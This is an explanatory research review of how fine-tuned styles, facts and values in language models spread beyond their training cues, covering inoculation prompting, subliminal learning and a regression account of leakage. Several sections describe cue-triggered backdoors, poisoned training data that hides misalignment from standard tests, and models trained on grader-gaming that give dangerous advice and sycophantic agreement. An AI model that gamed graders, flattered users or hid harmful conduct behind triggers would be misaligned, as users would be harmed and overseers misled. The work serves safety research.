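# Why trained styles, facts, skills and values spread differently beyond their training cue

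## Cues, traits and leakage

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which its developers first set by training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on a chosen set of examples, often a few thousand. Each example pairs a prompt with a reply, and training adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable after that prompt. Companies fine-tune models to turn them into assistants. Researchers also do it to find out how far what a model learns in one setting carries over to others.

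A model trained to behave a certain way only under a particular instruction may still behave that way, to a lesser degree, without the instruction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI. Training had rewarded a chatbot for using metaphors about creatures when a prompt asked for a nerdy character, and the chatbot then mentioned goblins under other characters, in conversations where they were irrelevant. This did little harm, but the same spread matters more when the behaviour is a readiness to deceive, or when a developer trains honesty in one setting and wants it in all of them.

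### How a dataset ties a trait to a cue

A chatbot's input usually begins with a system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation to set the assistant's role or rules. The user's message follows, and then the model writes its reply. Some system prompts run to many pages. The default for Alibaba's Qwen models, which are used in many of the experiments on this subject, is two short sentences that give the model's name and maker and call it a helpful assistant.

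A training example pairs a prompt with a reply. One example in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) has Qwen's default system prompt, a user request for a playful answer to a question about criticisms of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and a playful reply in French. Playfulness and French are both traits. A trait is any regularity in a model's outputs that training can strengthen, whether a style, a belief, a skill or a disposition. The request for a playful answer is a cue, a feature of the training prompts that accompanies the trait. A cue can be a system prompt, a tag, a name, a format or a topic. Some papers call it a trigger, especially when an attacker has planted it.

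The simplest way to tie traits to cues is to give each cue its own trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Every training reply was in capitals under the system prompt "You are Alice." and in Spanish under "You are Bob." A third set of examples paired an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt with replies in normal English. Only this set shows the model what to do when neither name is present, and many datasets have nothing like it.

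Its absence matters because of what fine-tuning optimises. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, follow a common practice and score only the words of the reply. Training then drives down the quantity

−Σ log p(reply | system prompt, user's message),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the reply and the sum runs over the training examples. The cue stands to the right of the bar. The model gets no training in producing the cue, only in replying when it is there. If every example contains the cue, no term in the sum bears directly on uncued prompts, and what happens there depends on how the network generalises.

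Dymkiewicz and colleagues also wrote every training reply twice, once with an unwanted trait and once without. For example, when a user asks for a haiku about summer, both replies are the same French poem, but one is in capitals. They had 5,000 such pairs for each of six combinations of model and trait, so they could switch a trait on or off under any prompt and leave nearly everything else in the example unchanged.

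Cues can be accidental. Riché and Warncke use the term conditionalization for when a model learns to show a trait substantially more strongly with a particular pattern from training than across a varied set of prompts without it. The pattern may have nothing to do with the trait. They put the sentence "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" at the head of a set of bad medical advice, and ran similar tests with other irrelevant sentences and datasets. In several setups, some traits were weaker without the irrelevant sentence, but in one, which taught Spanish and capitals together, irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over better. A default system prompt can also become a cue. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's trained preference for wolves tended to fade, sometimes to nothing, when the system prompt at test differed from the one in training.

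### Leakage and breadth

The literature does not always distinguish leakage from breadth. Leakage is the appearance of a cue-trained trait on prompts that lack the cue. Breadth is the range of topics and tasks on which the trait appears, with or without the cue. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on cookery questions that each start with the tag "[K]", and every reply ends in a proverb. Four results are possible.

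| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not leak** | Proverbs end the answers to cookery questions headed "[K]", and no others. | Proverbs end the answers to any question headed "[K]", on tax or chemistry as much as on soup. Without the tag there are none. |
| **Leaks** | Proverbs end the answers to cookery questions with or without the tag. Questions on tax get none. | Proverbs end answers on every subject, tag or no tag. |

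A trait in the top right cell can be mistaken for one that has leaked, because it appears across many kinds of task, though only when the cue is present. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. A Qwen model instructed to answer only in German produced 5,000 number lists for requests that opened with the name Michael. The same model without that instruction produced 100,000 lists for requests from Alice, from other names or from nobody in particular. No training example contained a German word, but a trait can still pass through such data, a known effect called subliminal learning. The experimenters fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the mixture and then asked it conversational questions, such as a request for a short story, with Michael's name, other names or no name in the prompt. It answered in German 72% of the time for Michael and 0%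 of the time for everyone else. The trait had spread broadly, from number lists to stories, with no measurable leakage.

Harmful conduct can follow the same pattern. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison only when the dish was fish. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. This is emergent misalignment (broad harmful conduct that follows training on narrow harmful examples) that depends on a cue, and a tester who asked only the standard questions would have judged the model safe. Breadth and leakage are harder to separate here because the cue is itself a topic, but it can be done. Harm in conversations that involve fish but have nothing to do with recipes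 counts towards breadth, while harm in conversations with no fish in them would be leakage.

Papers use the word leakage differently. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) applies it to a persona prompt that shifts a model's choices on matters the prompt never mentioned, while the prompt is still in force. This report calls that breadth. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, measure leakage and breadth separately. To score leakage, they remove the cue but keep the topic, using questions from the training domain under prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait. To measure what they call the trigger rate, they restore the training prompt or a close variant and ask open questions unrelated to the training task.

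### A ratio for leakage

A raw rate without the cue is a poor measure of leakage, since it ignores both how often the trait appeared before training and how well the model learned it in the first place. A simple ratio corrects for both:

leakage = (uncued rate after training − uncued rate before) ÷ (cued rate after training − cued rate before).

For example, a hypothetical trait might appear in 0% of answers before training, and afterwards in 80% of answers with the cue and 20% without it. The ratio is then 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, which means the increase without the cue was a quarter of the increase with it. A ratio of 0 means the trait increased only when the cue was present, and a ratio of 1 means it increased equally with and without the cue.

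Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, define the same ratio and call it k. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on replies in a set style, such as playful and brief, to requests that named one of the adjectives. They then tested eight traits, including brevity, playfulness, optimism and skepticism, with and without the adjective in the request. Across 32 measurements, k was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower where the effect was large. The ratio was 0 for the German answers of Clarke and colleagues, which were also a trained style, so results for one style may not hold for another. One plausible reason for the difference is that Clarke and colleagues included 100,000 training examples without the cue or the trait, while Wichers and colleagues included none.

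Results from Zhao and colleagues show why the rates before training must be subtracted. They trained a small Qwen model to accept harmful requests, using the absence of a system prompt as the cue, and acceptance without a system prompt rose from 0% to 100%. Under a malicious system prompt, the trained model also accepted 100% of requests, but the untrained model had already accepted 76.1%, so training added 23.9 points, for a ratio of 0.24. This ratio may understate the leakage, because a rate that starts at 76.1% cannot rise by more than 23.9 points. Under a system prompt that demanded refusal, where the starting rate did not limit the increase in this way, acceptance rose from 0% to 26.2%, for a ratio of 0.26.

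Zhao and colleagues prefer a difference to a ratio. They define "narrowness" as the rate under the training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts, excluding any that explicitly ask for the behaviour. A difference is steadier than a ratio when the trait is weak, but it reflects how strongly the model learned the trait as well as how far the trait spread. Suppose two models start without the trait, and after training one shows it 100% of the time with the cue and 50% without, while the other shows it 40% and 0% of the time. The first scores as narrower, at 50 against 40, even though it shows the trait half as often without the cue as with it and the second never shows it without the cue. The ratio ranks them correctly, at 0.5 and 0, but it is unreliable when the model has barely learned the trait. If training raises the cued rate by only two or three points, chance variation can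 produce almost any ratio. If the model never learned the trait, the ratio is undefined, as happened when Clarke and colleagues trained on Michael's 5,000 lists alone and the model answered nobody in German.

Not all published leakage scores use this ratio. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also subtract the score before training, but they divide by the rise in a model that learned the trait with no cue in its training prompts, and they cut the result off at 0 and 1. Their figures compare one training method with another and do not measure the share of a cued trait that appears without its cue.

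Researchers can test a model "without the cue" using many different prompts, and the choice can change the measured leakage a good deal, so a leakage figure means little without a list of the prompts used. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested a model trained on reckless financial advice with six families of prompt that did not ask for recklessness, and averaged the results. One family had no system prompt. The others copied the shape of the cue (a request for thorough financial advice), negated the cue, borrowed a keyword from it (a driving instructor warning against reckless manoeuvres), described a neighbouring role such as a retail banker, or cast the model as an astronomer. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on examples of gaming a grader gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under its training prompt, up from 4.3% before training. Under a look-alike prompt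 that never appeared in training, the rate rose from 5.0% to 9.5%, which is 0.39 times the increase under the training prompt. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate barely changed.

### Four kinds of trait

Traits can be sorted by how often they have a chance to show. A style, such as writing in capitals, writing in French or frequently mentioning goblins, can appear in almost any output, and a computer can measure capitals by counting letters. An implanted fact shows only when its subject comes up, so a model trained to state that a certain bridge opened in 1931 gives no sign of this in a conversation about cooking. A skill, such as solving equations or writing working code, shows when a task calls for it.

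A value shows when a choice sets one good against another. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a convenient example because Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained it alongside plain styles and had to score both. Their rubric for sycophancy covers unjustified agreement, flattery or validation at the expense of honest engagement. Politeness does not count, and neither does agreeing with a user who is right. A model therefore registers as sycophantic only where pleasing the user and being honest pull apart, and the experimenters had to rewrite their test questions so that users confidently stated doubtful beliefs. (Some traits fit the scheme badly, optimism among them.)

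Differences in how often questions give a trait a chance to appear do not by themselves bias the leakage ratio, as long as the same questions are asked with and without the cue. If only one test question in ten poses the relevant choice, an 80% rate with the cue becomes 8% and a 20% rate without it becomes 2%, so the ratio is still 0.25. But the estimate is less precise, because a hundred answers in each condition would contain only about eight cases with the cue and two without it.

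Tests of values often require the model to extend a trait to a new kind of situation, which a test for capitals does not. Zhao and colleagues trained sycophancy on conversations in which the user proposes a correct solution to a problem and the assistant praises the user before solving it, so flattery never conflicted with truth. In the test, the user's solution was wrong, and the score was the rate at which the model confirmed it. Even with the training prompt in place, the model could score only by extending the trait to cases where flattery and truth conflict.

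### The question

Do values leak more than styles, facts and skills? If so, is the cause something about values themselves, or the way people train and test them?

One possible explanation is that a fine-tuned assistant has a central character that it expresses across many prompts, so training that changes this character changes behaviour across those prompts. Zhao and colleagues propose a version of this in which all contexts share a default persona. They found that behaviours spread further when the training prompt evoked something close to that default, as measured inside the network before fine-tuning. Values would then leak more because honesty or malice is part of a character in a way that writing in capital letters is not. But one of the four behaviours in their study was mentioning goblins. If a verbal tic can spread through the shared persona, the persona does not yet explain why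 values should spread more than anything else.

A second possible explanation is that the difference comes from the training data. Clarke and colleagues' model was trained on the same 5,000 number lists alongside different sets of other examples. Depending only on those other examples, it learned either nothing that showed in conversation or a trait that appeared only with one name. If researchers tend to train styles with contrasting examples and values without them, values will seem to leak more, regardless of their nature. The last possibility is that the difference comes from the tests, since a value score can depend on how a judge reads an open-ended answer, while a style score depends on a count.

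An experiment to separate these explanations would train a style and a value into the same model under the same cue, with equal numbers of contrasting examples for each, and then test both on questions where both could appear. Few studies come close to this design, so most of the evidence comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

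## How training divides a trait between the cue and everything else

In the earlier example, a model was trained on cookery questions that all start with "[K]" and replies that all end in a proverb. At least three rules fit this data perfectly: the proverbs could depend on the tag, on cookery, or partly on each. The rules differ only on prompts that the training data left out. If the proverbs depend on cookery, the trait will leak to untagged cookery questions. If they depend on the tag, the trait will be broad, appearing on tagged questions about other subjects, but will not leak to untagged ones.

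Adding another thousand tagged recipes does not help, because they fit all three rules as well as the first thousand did. Which rule the network learns depends on how fine-tuning changes it. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already represents some features of a prompt strongly and others weakly. It changes the weights only slightly, so it tends to attach a new trait to whichever feature gives the largest effect for the smallest change. A prompt's cooking topic probably alters the network's internal state far more than a three-character tag does.

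Clarke and colleagues point to a similar problem in animal conditioning, described by the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model. An animal that already connects a light with food learns little about a tone that sounds along with the light. If the light then appears several times without food, that connection weakens, and the animal can learn to connect the tone with food instead. In fine-tuning, the counterpart of the light without food is a clean example, which has the task but neither the cue nor the trait. For instance, an untagged cookery question answered without proverbs rules out cookery alone as the trigger for proverbs.

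### Clean data and the German number lists

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which a model barely learns a hidden trait until someone adds clean data. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscience in which diluting a remedy is supposed to make it stronger. Clean data had previously seemed either to weaken a hidden trait or to make no difference to it. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found no difference when planting a simple backdoor (a response hidden behind a trigger) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. 250 malicious documents were enough, regardless of how much other data surrounded them.

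Their main experiment uses German number lists. It extends a finding from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) that a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from an owl-loving model. Michael's 5,000 lists produced no German on their own, and the 72% rate appeared only when the experimenters mixed in the 100,000 clean lists.

Larger mixtures also take more training steps, but repeating the same 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took still gave 0% German answers. Twenty times as many of Michael's lists, with no clean ones, gave at most 4%, and those few German answers were about as common for names the model had never seen as for Michael. When the experimenters fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the mixture, no German appeared if every list was clean or every list was Michael's, but a mixture with 30% of Michael's lists gave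 58.7%. A second set of runs gave only 36.7% for that mixture, so the height of the peak is uncertain. When they deleted the names from all the prompts, the German disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some that had exceeded 90%.

### A persona, misalignment and a digit classifier

The number lists contain nothing visibly German, so the effect might have been specific to subliminal learning. To check, Clarke and colleagues ran a similar test with bird names. Earlier work had shown that training GPT-4.1 on archaic bird names could make it answer like someone from the 19th century, though smaller open models hardly did so. In 600 of the new training examples, Michael asked for a bird and the answer was a name from Audubon's *Birds of America* that has since fallen out of use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". In the clean examples, James or Alice asked, and the answer was a name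 from the same book that people still use.

With Michael's 600 examples alone, the Qwen model gave 19th-century answers to Michael's general questions 8.1% of the time. With 20,000 clean examples added, it did so 71.9% of the time, while the average for James and Alice never rose above 6.1%. These rates are too high in absolute terms, because the language model that scored the answers marked too many as 19th-century. A person checked 220 answers it had marked that way, all from a second model, Google's Gemma, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained stray archaic fragments, but these too appeared only for Michael.

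The misalignment experiment trained models on examples of gaming a grader, and its cue was a system prompt saying that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. This is inoculation prompting, which *Inoculation Prompting* describes as asking for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model learns less of it. Every version of the training set had 970 examples. When all of them were cued, 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions under the cue were misaligned, little more than before training. When the experimenters replaced four fifths of these bad examples, leaving 194 cued ones alongside 776 of the model's own honest attempts at similar tasks under an ordinary prompt, the rate more than doubled to 15.7%. One of the resulting answers told a user to wait and see after a four-year-old might have swallowed a button battery. The experimenters reported each run at its worst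 point, which slightly inflates the rates (models trained only on clean data scored 5.4% by the same method), but not by enough to explain the rise.

The mechanism is easier to see in a much simpler network, a small classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white square in the bottom right corner and wrongly labelled as a 7, and on 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the square. The network mostly attached the wrong label to the kind of digit rather than to the square. It read 83.5% of 0s to 4s without the square as 7s, but only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with it.

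Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the square reversed this. The network stopped misclassifying plain 0s to 4s, and it classified 60.5% of the marked 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s had no such effect and left that figure at 6.2%. The clean 0s to 4s therefore removed the leakage and made the trait broader under the cue.

### The regression account

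Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line while keeping its coefficients small. They treat the amount of the trait in a reply as a sum,

trait = β_task × (task feature) + β_trig × (trigger feature) + noise,

and choose the two coefficients to minimise

Σ (observed trait − fitted trait)² + λ (β_task² + β_trig²).

The coefficients stand for changes from the original model. The penalty λ represents the tendency of fine-tuning to stay near its starting point.

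To see what the penalty does, suppose that in every cued example the task feature is 2, the trigger feature is 1 and the trait is 1, and that λ is very small. With cued data only, the fit must satisfy 2β_task + β_trig = 1, and infinitely many pairs do. Putting all the weight on the trigger (β_task = 0, β_trig = 1) gives a penalty of λ, and putting it all on the task (β_task = 0.5, β_trig = 0) gives 0.25λ. The penalty is smallest, at 0.2λ, when β_task = 0.4 and β_trig = 0.2. The task then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the trait and the trigger contributes 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

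We now add clean examples, in which the task feature is still 2 but the trigger feature and the trait are both 0. Fitting them requires 2β_task = 0, so β_task falls to nearly 0 and β_trig rises to nearly 1. The penalty becomes five times larger, but λ is so small that this hardly affects the fit. The fitted trait on each kind of prompt changes as follows.

| Test prompt | Cued data only | Cued and clean data |
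|---|---|---|
| Training task, with the cue | 1.0 | about 1 |
| Training task, no cue | 0.8 | about 0 |
| Other task, with the cue | 0.2 | about 1 |
| Other task, no cue | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows match the digit classifier's results, where the trait disappeared on plain 0s to 4s and appeared on marked 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s.

In the general version, the share of the trait that ends up with the trigger is

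L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of cued examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the cued ones. The constant a is λ divided by the square of the task feature, and c is λ divided by the square of the trigger feature. In the small case, a = λ/4 and c = λ. Without clean data, c/a is 4 and c/n_p is almost 0, so L = 1/5, which agrees with the 0.2 above. With well-matched clean data, the last term also shrinks towards 0 and L approaches 1.

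Clarke and colleagues assume a much larger gap between the features than 2 to 1, since their trigger is only a name. For illustration, they set a to 50 and c to 1,500, which makes the task feature about five and a half times the trigger feature. L is then 0.03 with 5,000 cued lists alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean lists added. More clean data could not raise it above 0.77. L is a share of the trait, not the percentage of answers in German; the account assumes only that this percentage rises with the share. It also assumes that ordinary chat prompts contain none of the task feature, so only the trigger's share can show there.

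### How well the account fits

The equation implies that clean data should help less when it is less similar to the cued data. Clarke and colleagues tested this by replacing the clean examples in the reward-hacking experiment with common public datasets. Misalignment under the cue was 15.7% with the original clean examples, 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems, which was no higher than with no clean data. General instructions also gave 0% German in the number-list experiment and almost no 19th-century answers in the bird experiment, where the best contrast for an archaic bird name was the modern name of the same bird.

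They also measured internal shifts in two of the German-trained models. Instructing the original model to answer in German shifts its internal state, and they measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the same direction on chat prompts. The model trained only on 100,000 of Michael's lists had moved 100 units on prompts from Michael and 51 on prompts from others, too little for German to appear in its answers. The model trained on the mixture had moved 600 units for Michael and about 30 for others. The leakage ratio for these shifts is about 0.5 in the first model and 0.05 in the second.

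This fits the general idea better than the equation. If chat prompts contained none of the task feature, a model trained only on Michael's lists should not have moved towards German for other users. Ordinary conversation must therefore share some of what fine-tuning treated as "the task", perhaps only that an assistant is replying to a user. That would also help explain why playfulness and brevity leaked almost completely in the experiments of Wichers and colleagues. They both trained and tested on ordinary requests, so everything but the cue carried over from training to testing.

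Several results do not fit the equation, in which training on cued data alone gives the trigger almost none of the trait, however much data there is. Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 of his lists without any clean ones, and with 200,000 it did so every time, while never answering anyone else in German. It evidently learned to separate the name from the task without contrasting examples. Qwen did much the same with 30,000 lists, at rates of 28% to 70%, when the experimenters inserted Michael's name after the German-speaking model had written the lists. The account does not represent that difference.

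The training algorithm also mattered a great deal. Most fine-tuning uses an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. When Clarke and colleagues used plain gradient descent on the bird names, 19th-century answers appeared at similarly low rates with Michael's name (8.8%) and without it (10.1%), even though the training set included clean examples. The number-list version of that test produced no German. Too little training may be part of the reason, but the result suggests that how a trait divides between cue and task depends on more than the data.

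All the language experiments used artificial datasets and models of 4 or 8 billion parameters, but there is some evidence that larger models also learn arbitrary cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines Tülu 3, a family of open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. The models learned accidental associations from the data, such as giving short replies in Malay and Indonesian, or dropping the usual opening pleasantry when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". All three models did this, the smallest most consistently.

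### A baseline for comparing traits

In the regression account, the size of the trait cancels out of L, and no other term in the equation depends on what the trait is. The baseline hypothesis is therefore that leakage depends on how much contrast the data contains and how easily the network picks up the cue compared with everything else in the prompt, regardless of the kind of trait. The same rise with clean data appeared for a language, a preference for owls, a 19th-century persona and misalignment. The final rates differed widely, but so did the datasets. In another number-list experiment, where a misaligned model wrote the lists, misalignment for Michael reached 74.6%, about as high as German did.

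The strength of the cue mattered in an experiment on risky financial advice. Clarke and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 6,000 examples of such advice with no clean data, and in some runs every example had a system prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. Without that prompt in training, 54.0% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. With it, the rate was 53.4% when the prompt was present at test and 11.3% when it was absent. A cue that already describes the trait can evidently hold most of it without any contrast. When the experimenters rotated the prompt among sixteen wordings, the rate without it rose to 24.2%. (At a higher learning rate the prompt gave no protection.)

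The widest evidence on contrast comes from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, who studied six unwanted traits, including styles and values. For each trait, 95% of the training replies showed it and 5% were clean. One method put the cue on every example, including the clean ones. Another removed the cue from the clean examples, gave them various other system prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are averages over the study's six families of prompts without the cue.

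| Unwanted trait | Cue on every example | Clean examples uncued and repeated | Trained on clean replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |

Contrast reduced the uncued score for every trait. Repetition alone does not explain this, because repeating the clean examples just as often with the cue left on them did worse on average. Leakage rose substantially when the experimenters mixed replies with the unwanted trait into the uncued examples, but changed little when they mixed clean replies into the cued ones.

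The raw scores in the first column don't establish that values leak more than styles, because the untrained models did not start from zero. Before training, under a standard assistant prompt, the sycophancy score was already 27.8 and the capitals score 4.9. Training raised sycophancy by about 23 points and capitals by about 26. The three kinds of harmful advice rose more, by 46 to 71 points, but each advice test stayed on the one subject that the model had trained on, while the tests for capitals, poetic style and sycophancy used general requests. A fixed subject is a strong feature that every example shares, and the baseline predicts more leakage when such a feature is present. The traits were also divided among five models, which makes any ranking of them doubtful.

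The same account could also explain how values spread through a central character. If the network has a strong feature for the assistant's own character, active in every conversation, and dishonesty attaches to that feature more readily than capital letters do, then a value would leak more than a style even with the same cue and the same contrast. The financial-advice experiment is weak evidence for this. Training on the advice without a cue made the model misaligned on unrelated prompts. When the experimenters marked the advice with a meaningless tag and added 30,000 general instruction examples, misalignment was 38.7% to 43.5% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it, although general instructions had made no difference with the German number lists. Apparently, the misalignment would otherwise have attached to a feature that general conversation shares. That feature could be the assistant's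 character, or it could be ordinary English prose, which financial advice contains and a list of numbers does not.

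## Styles and formats, alone and paired with other traits under one cue

Comparing two traits is fairest when both occur in the same replies under the same cue. The model, the number of examples, the clean data and the rest of the prompt are then the same for both traits, so none of these can explain why one leaks and the other doesn't. Few researchers have set out to make this comparison, but work on inoculation prompting has produced many examples.

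Inoculation prompting is used when training data teaches both something useful and something unwanted. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in French, but all the available French answers are in capitals. The developer adds an instruction such as "You write every response in ALL CAPS" to each training prompt, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the instruction after training. If the method works, the model still answers in French but doesn't use all capitals. Tan et al. and Wichers et al. introduced the method independently in 2025, and according to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has since used it in training Claude Opus 4.6.

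The comparison is still uneven because an inoculation prompt describes only one of the two traits. Some of the later experiments used a fairer cue that was unrelated to either trait.

### Spanish and capital letters

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems whose answers a language model had rewritten in capitalised Spanish. They then gave it 100 general chat requests. Without inoculation, both traits carried over from maths to chat. When every training prompt had included "You always speak in Spanish.", the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training prompts had asked for capitals instead, the capitals almost disappeared and the Spanish remained.

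The separation wasn't clean, though, because the Spanish instruction also weakened the capitals, which it didn't mention. The experimenters could not say why. They repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 2,000 examples. After inoculation against capitals, every answer under a standard assistant prompt was in ordinary lower-case Spanish. After inoculation against Spanish, only 35% of answers under that prompt were in capitalised English. This apparent leakage of capitals more than doubled, to 75%, when the system prompt instead made a two-word request for brevity. Neither test prompt had appeared in training.

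In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, so the two traits never occurred together. A model trained on them without inoculation answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half had the Spanish instruction, the model reliably answered in French. The French examples served as clean data because they showed the model how to answer when nobody had asked for Spanish.

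Tan and colleagues think that inoculation works by making the trait less surprising. If the prompt already makes a Spanish reply likely, training on Spanish replies needs to change little, so the weights that govern other prompts change less. To test this, they taught a Qwen model to answer in German as Alice and in Spanish as Bob, then trained it further on German answers alone. German spread to Bob's answers when the further training used a standard assistant prompt, but not when it used "You are Alice." Without the first stage, however, an ordinary Qwen model trained on German answers under "You are Alice." also answered in German as Bob.

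The trait, the cue and the later training data were the same with and without the first stage, so the model's existing link between Alice and German kept the German from spreading beyond the cue. A name with no such link did not prevent the spread, at least without clean examples like those that confined German to Michael in the number-list experiments.

### Low uncued rates with a leakage ratio of 1

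The toy experiment by Wichers and colleagues, which gave leakage ratios close to 1, seems to conflict with the success of inoculation. If styles leak almost completely, asking for a style during training should not keep it out of ordinary answers. The conflict disappears once the amount of learning is taken into account. Let T* be the level of the trait in the training replies, and suppose that training brings the model all the way to T* when the cue is present. Then

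change without the cue = k × (T* − level with the cue before training),

where k is the leakage ratio. Take a hypothetical model that scores 20 out of 100 for brevity on ordinary requests and 85 when someone asks for brevity, and train it on replies that score 90. Without inoculation, its ordinary score rises from 20 to 90. With inoculation, the cued score has only 5 points left to gain. Even if k is 1 and the whole gain leaks, the ordinary score rises only to 25. The model looks as if it has learned to be brief only on request, when in fact it has learned very little.

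A low uncued rate can therefore mean that the model learned the trait and confined it to the cue, or that, with the cue present, it had little to learn. Only the leakage ratio distinguishes these two cases, but most papers on inoculation report the uncued rate alone.

The equation also explains some of the side effects. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief replies, using requests for brevity as the cue, and the model kept almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. They then trained it on empathetic, playful replies, using requests for playfulness, the unwanted trait, as the cue, and the model learned neither trait. Replies written to be playful already tend to be empathetic, so the cue left little empathy to learn. In one case, the cue produced more of a trait than the training replies contained, and training reduced that trait, as the equation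 predicts.

Traits as different as brevity and empathy had ratios near 1, which is some evidence against a large difference between plain styles and traits closer to character. However, the cued requests ended with a line such as "Write a playful response." and the uncued ones with "Write a response." Because these lines differ by only one adjective, the ratio is likely to be high for any trait.

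The larger experiments in the same paper support the idea that a cue works better when it already elicits the trait. In four out of five cases, prompts that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training protected better against it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth case used a model without instruction training, which did not respond to the prompts.

In one of these experiments, Wichers and colleagues paired a style with a value by training a small Gemma model on conversations in which the assistant praises the user and confirms a correct solution to a maths problem. Training prompts that asked for praise reduced praise in later answers, but the model still agreed with wrong solutions at least as often as before. Prompts that told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced this agreement. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made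 the same prompt much less effective. Each prompt reduced the trait it described, so the different results for praise and agreement may have more to do with the prompts' wording than with one trait being a style and the other a value.

### Irrelevant sentences as cues

A sentence about honey or the rotation of Venus doesn't elicit French or playfulness, so it leaves the model as much to learn as an ordinary prompt. If a trait is weaker without the sentence, the model has probably tied the trait to it. In both founding papers, irrelevant prompts used as controls had little effect. Riché and Warncke tested more of these prompts on seven datasets adapted from those papers and found that the effect varied widely. The table gives their grading of the results.

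| Training data | Did irrelevant sentences suppress traits? | Did a fixed inoculation prompt suppress both traits? | Did rephrasing the prompt bring traits back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly |
| Spanish and capitals | No, traits spread further | Strongly | Strongly |
| Bad medical advice | Moderately | Strongly | Strongly |
| Insecure code | Moderately | Strongly | Strongly |
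| Gaming a grader | Moderately | Strongly | Strongly |
| Code that passes only the visible test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic forum replies | Moderately | Moderately | Inconclusive |

The first dataset had about 10,000 replies for each pair of styles: French and playful, French and capitals, or poetic and skeptical. The cue was a line at the start of the user's message. When the test replaced the cue with a neutral line ("Give a response to the following message:"), irrelevant sentences partly or completely suppressed some of the traits, but a fact about bismuth had almost no effect on the poetic and skeptical pair. When the test used no opening line, both the irrelevant sentences and the inoculation prompts completely suppressed both traits.

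This is close to the toy experiment of Wichers and colleagues, but the result is nearly the opposite. The test prompts probably explain much of the difference. Some of the style appears when the prompt includes a neutral line with the same form as the cue, but none appears without that line. The amount of training may matter too, since Riché and Warncke found more suppression with larger datasets, and their dataset was about six times the size of the one Wichers and colleagues used.

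Spanish and capitals behaved differently. They were trained on maths problems and tested in general chat, as in the original experiment. Irrelevant sentences in the training prompts made both traits appear more often in chat, which Riché and Warncke call surprising. On new maths problems, both traits were near their maximum whatever the training prompt. Dataset size made no clear difference. French, poetry, Spanish and capitals are all plain styles, so the kind of trait cannot explain why an irrelevant sentence reduced the spread of some and increased the spread of others. The maths dataset is narrower than the web instructions used for the style pairs, which may have changed what the network treated as the cue, but nobody has tested this.

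Each fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both Spanish and capitals, although it described only one of them. Tan and colleagues reported a better result with very similar data, where inoculating against capitals left the Spanish intact.

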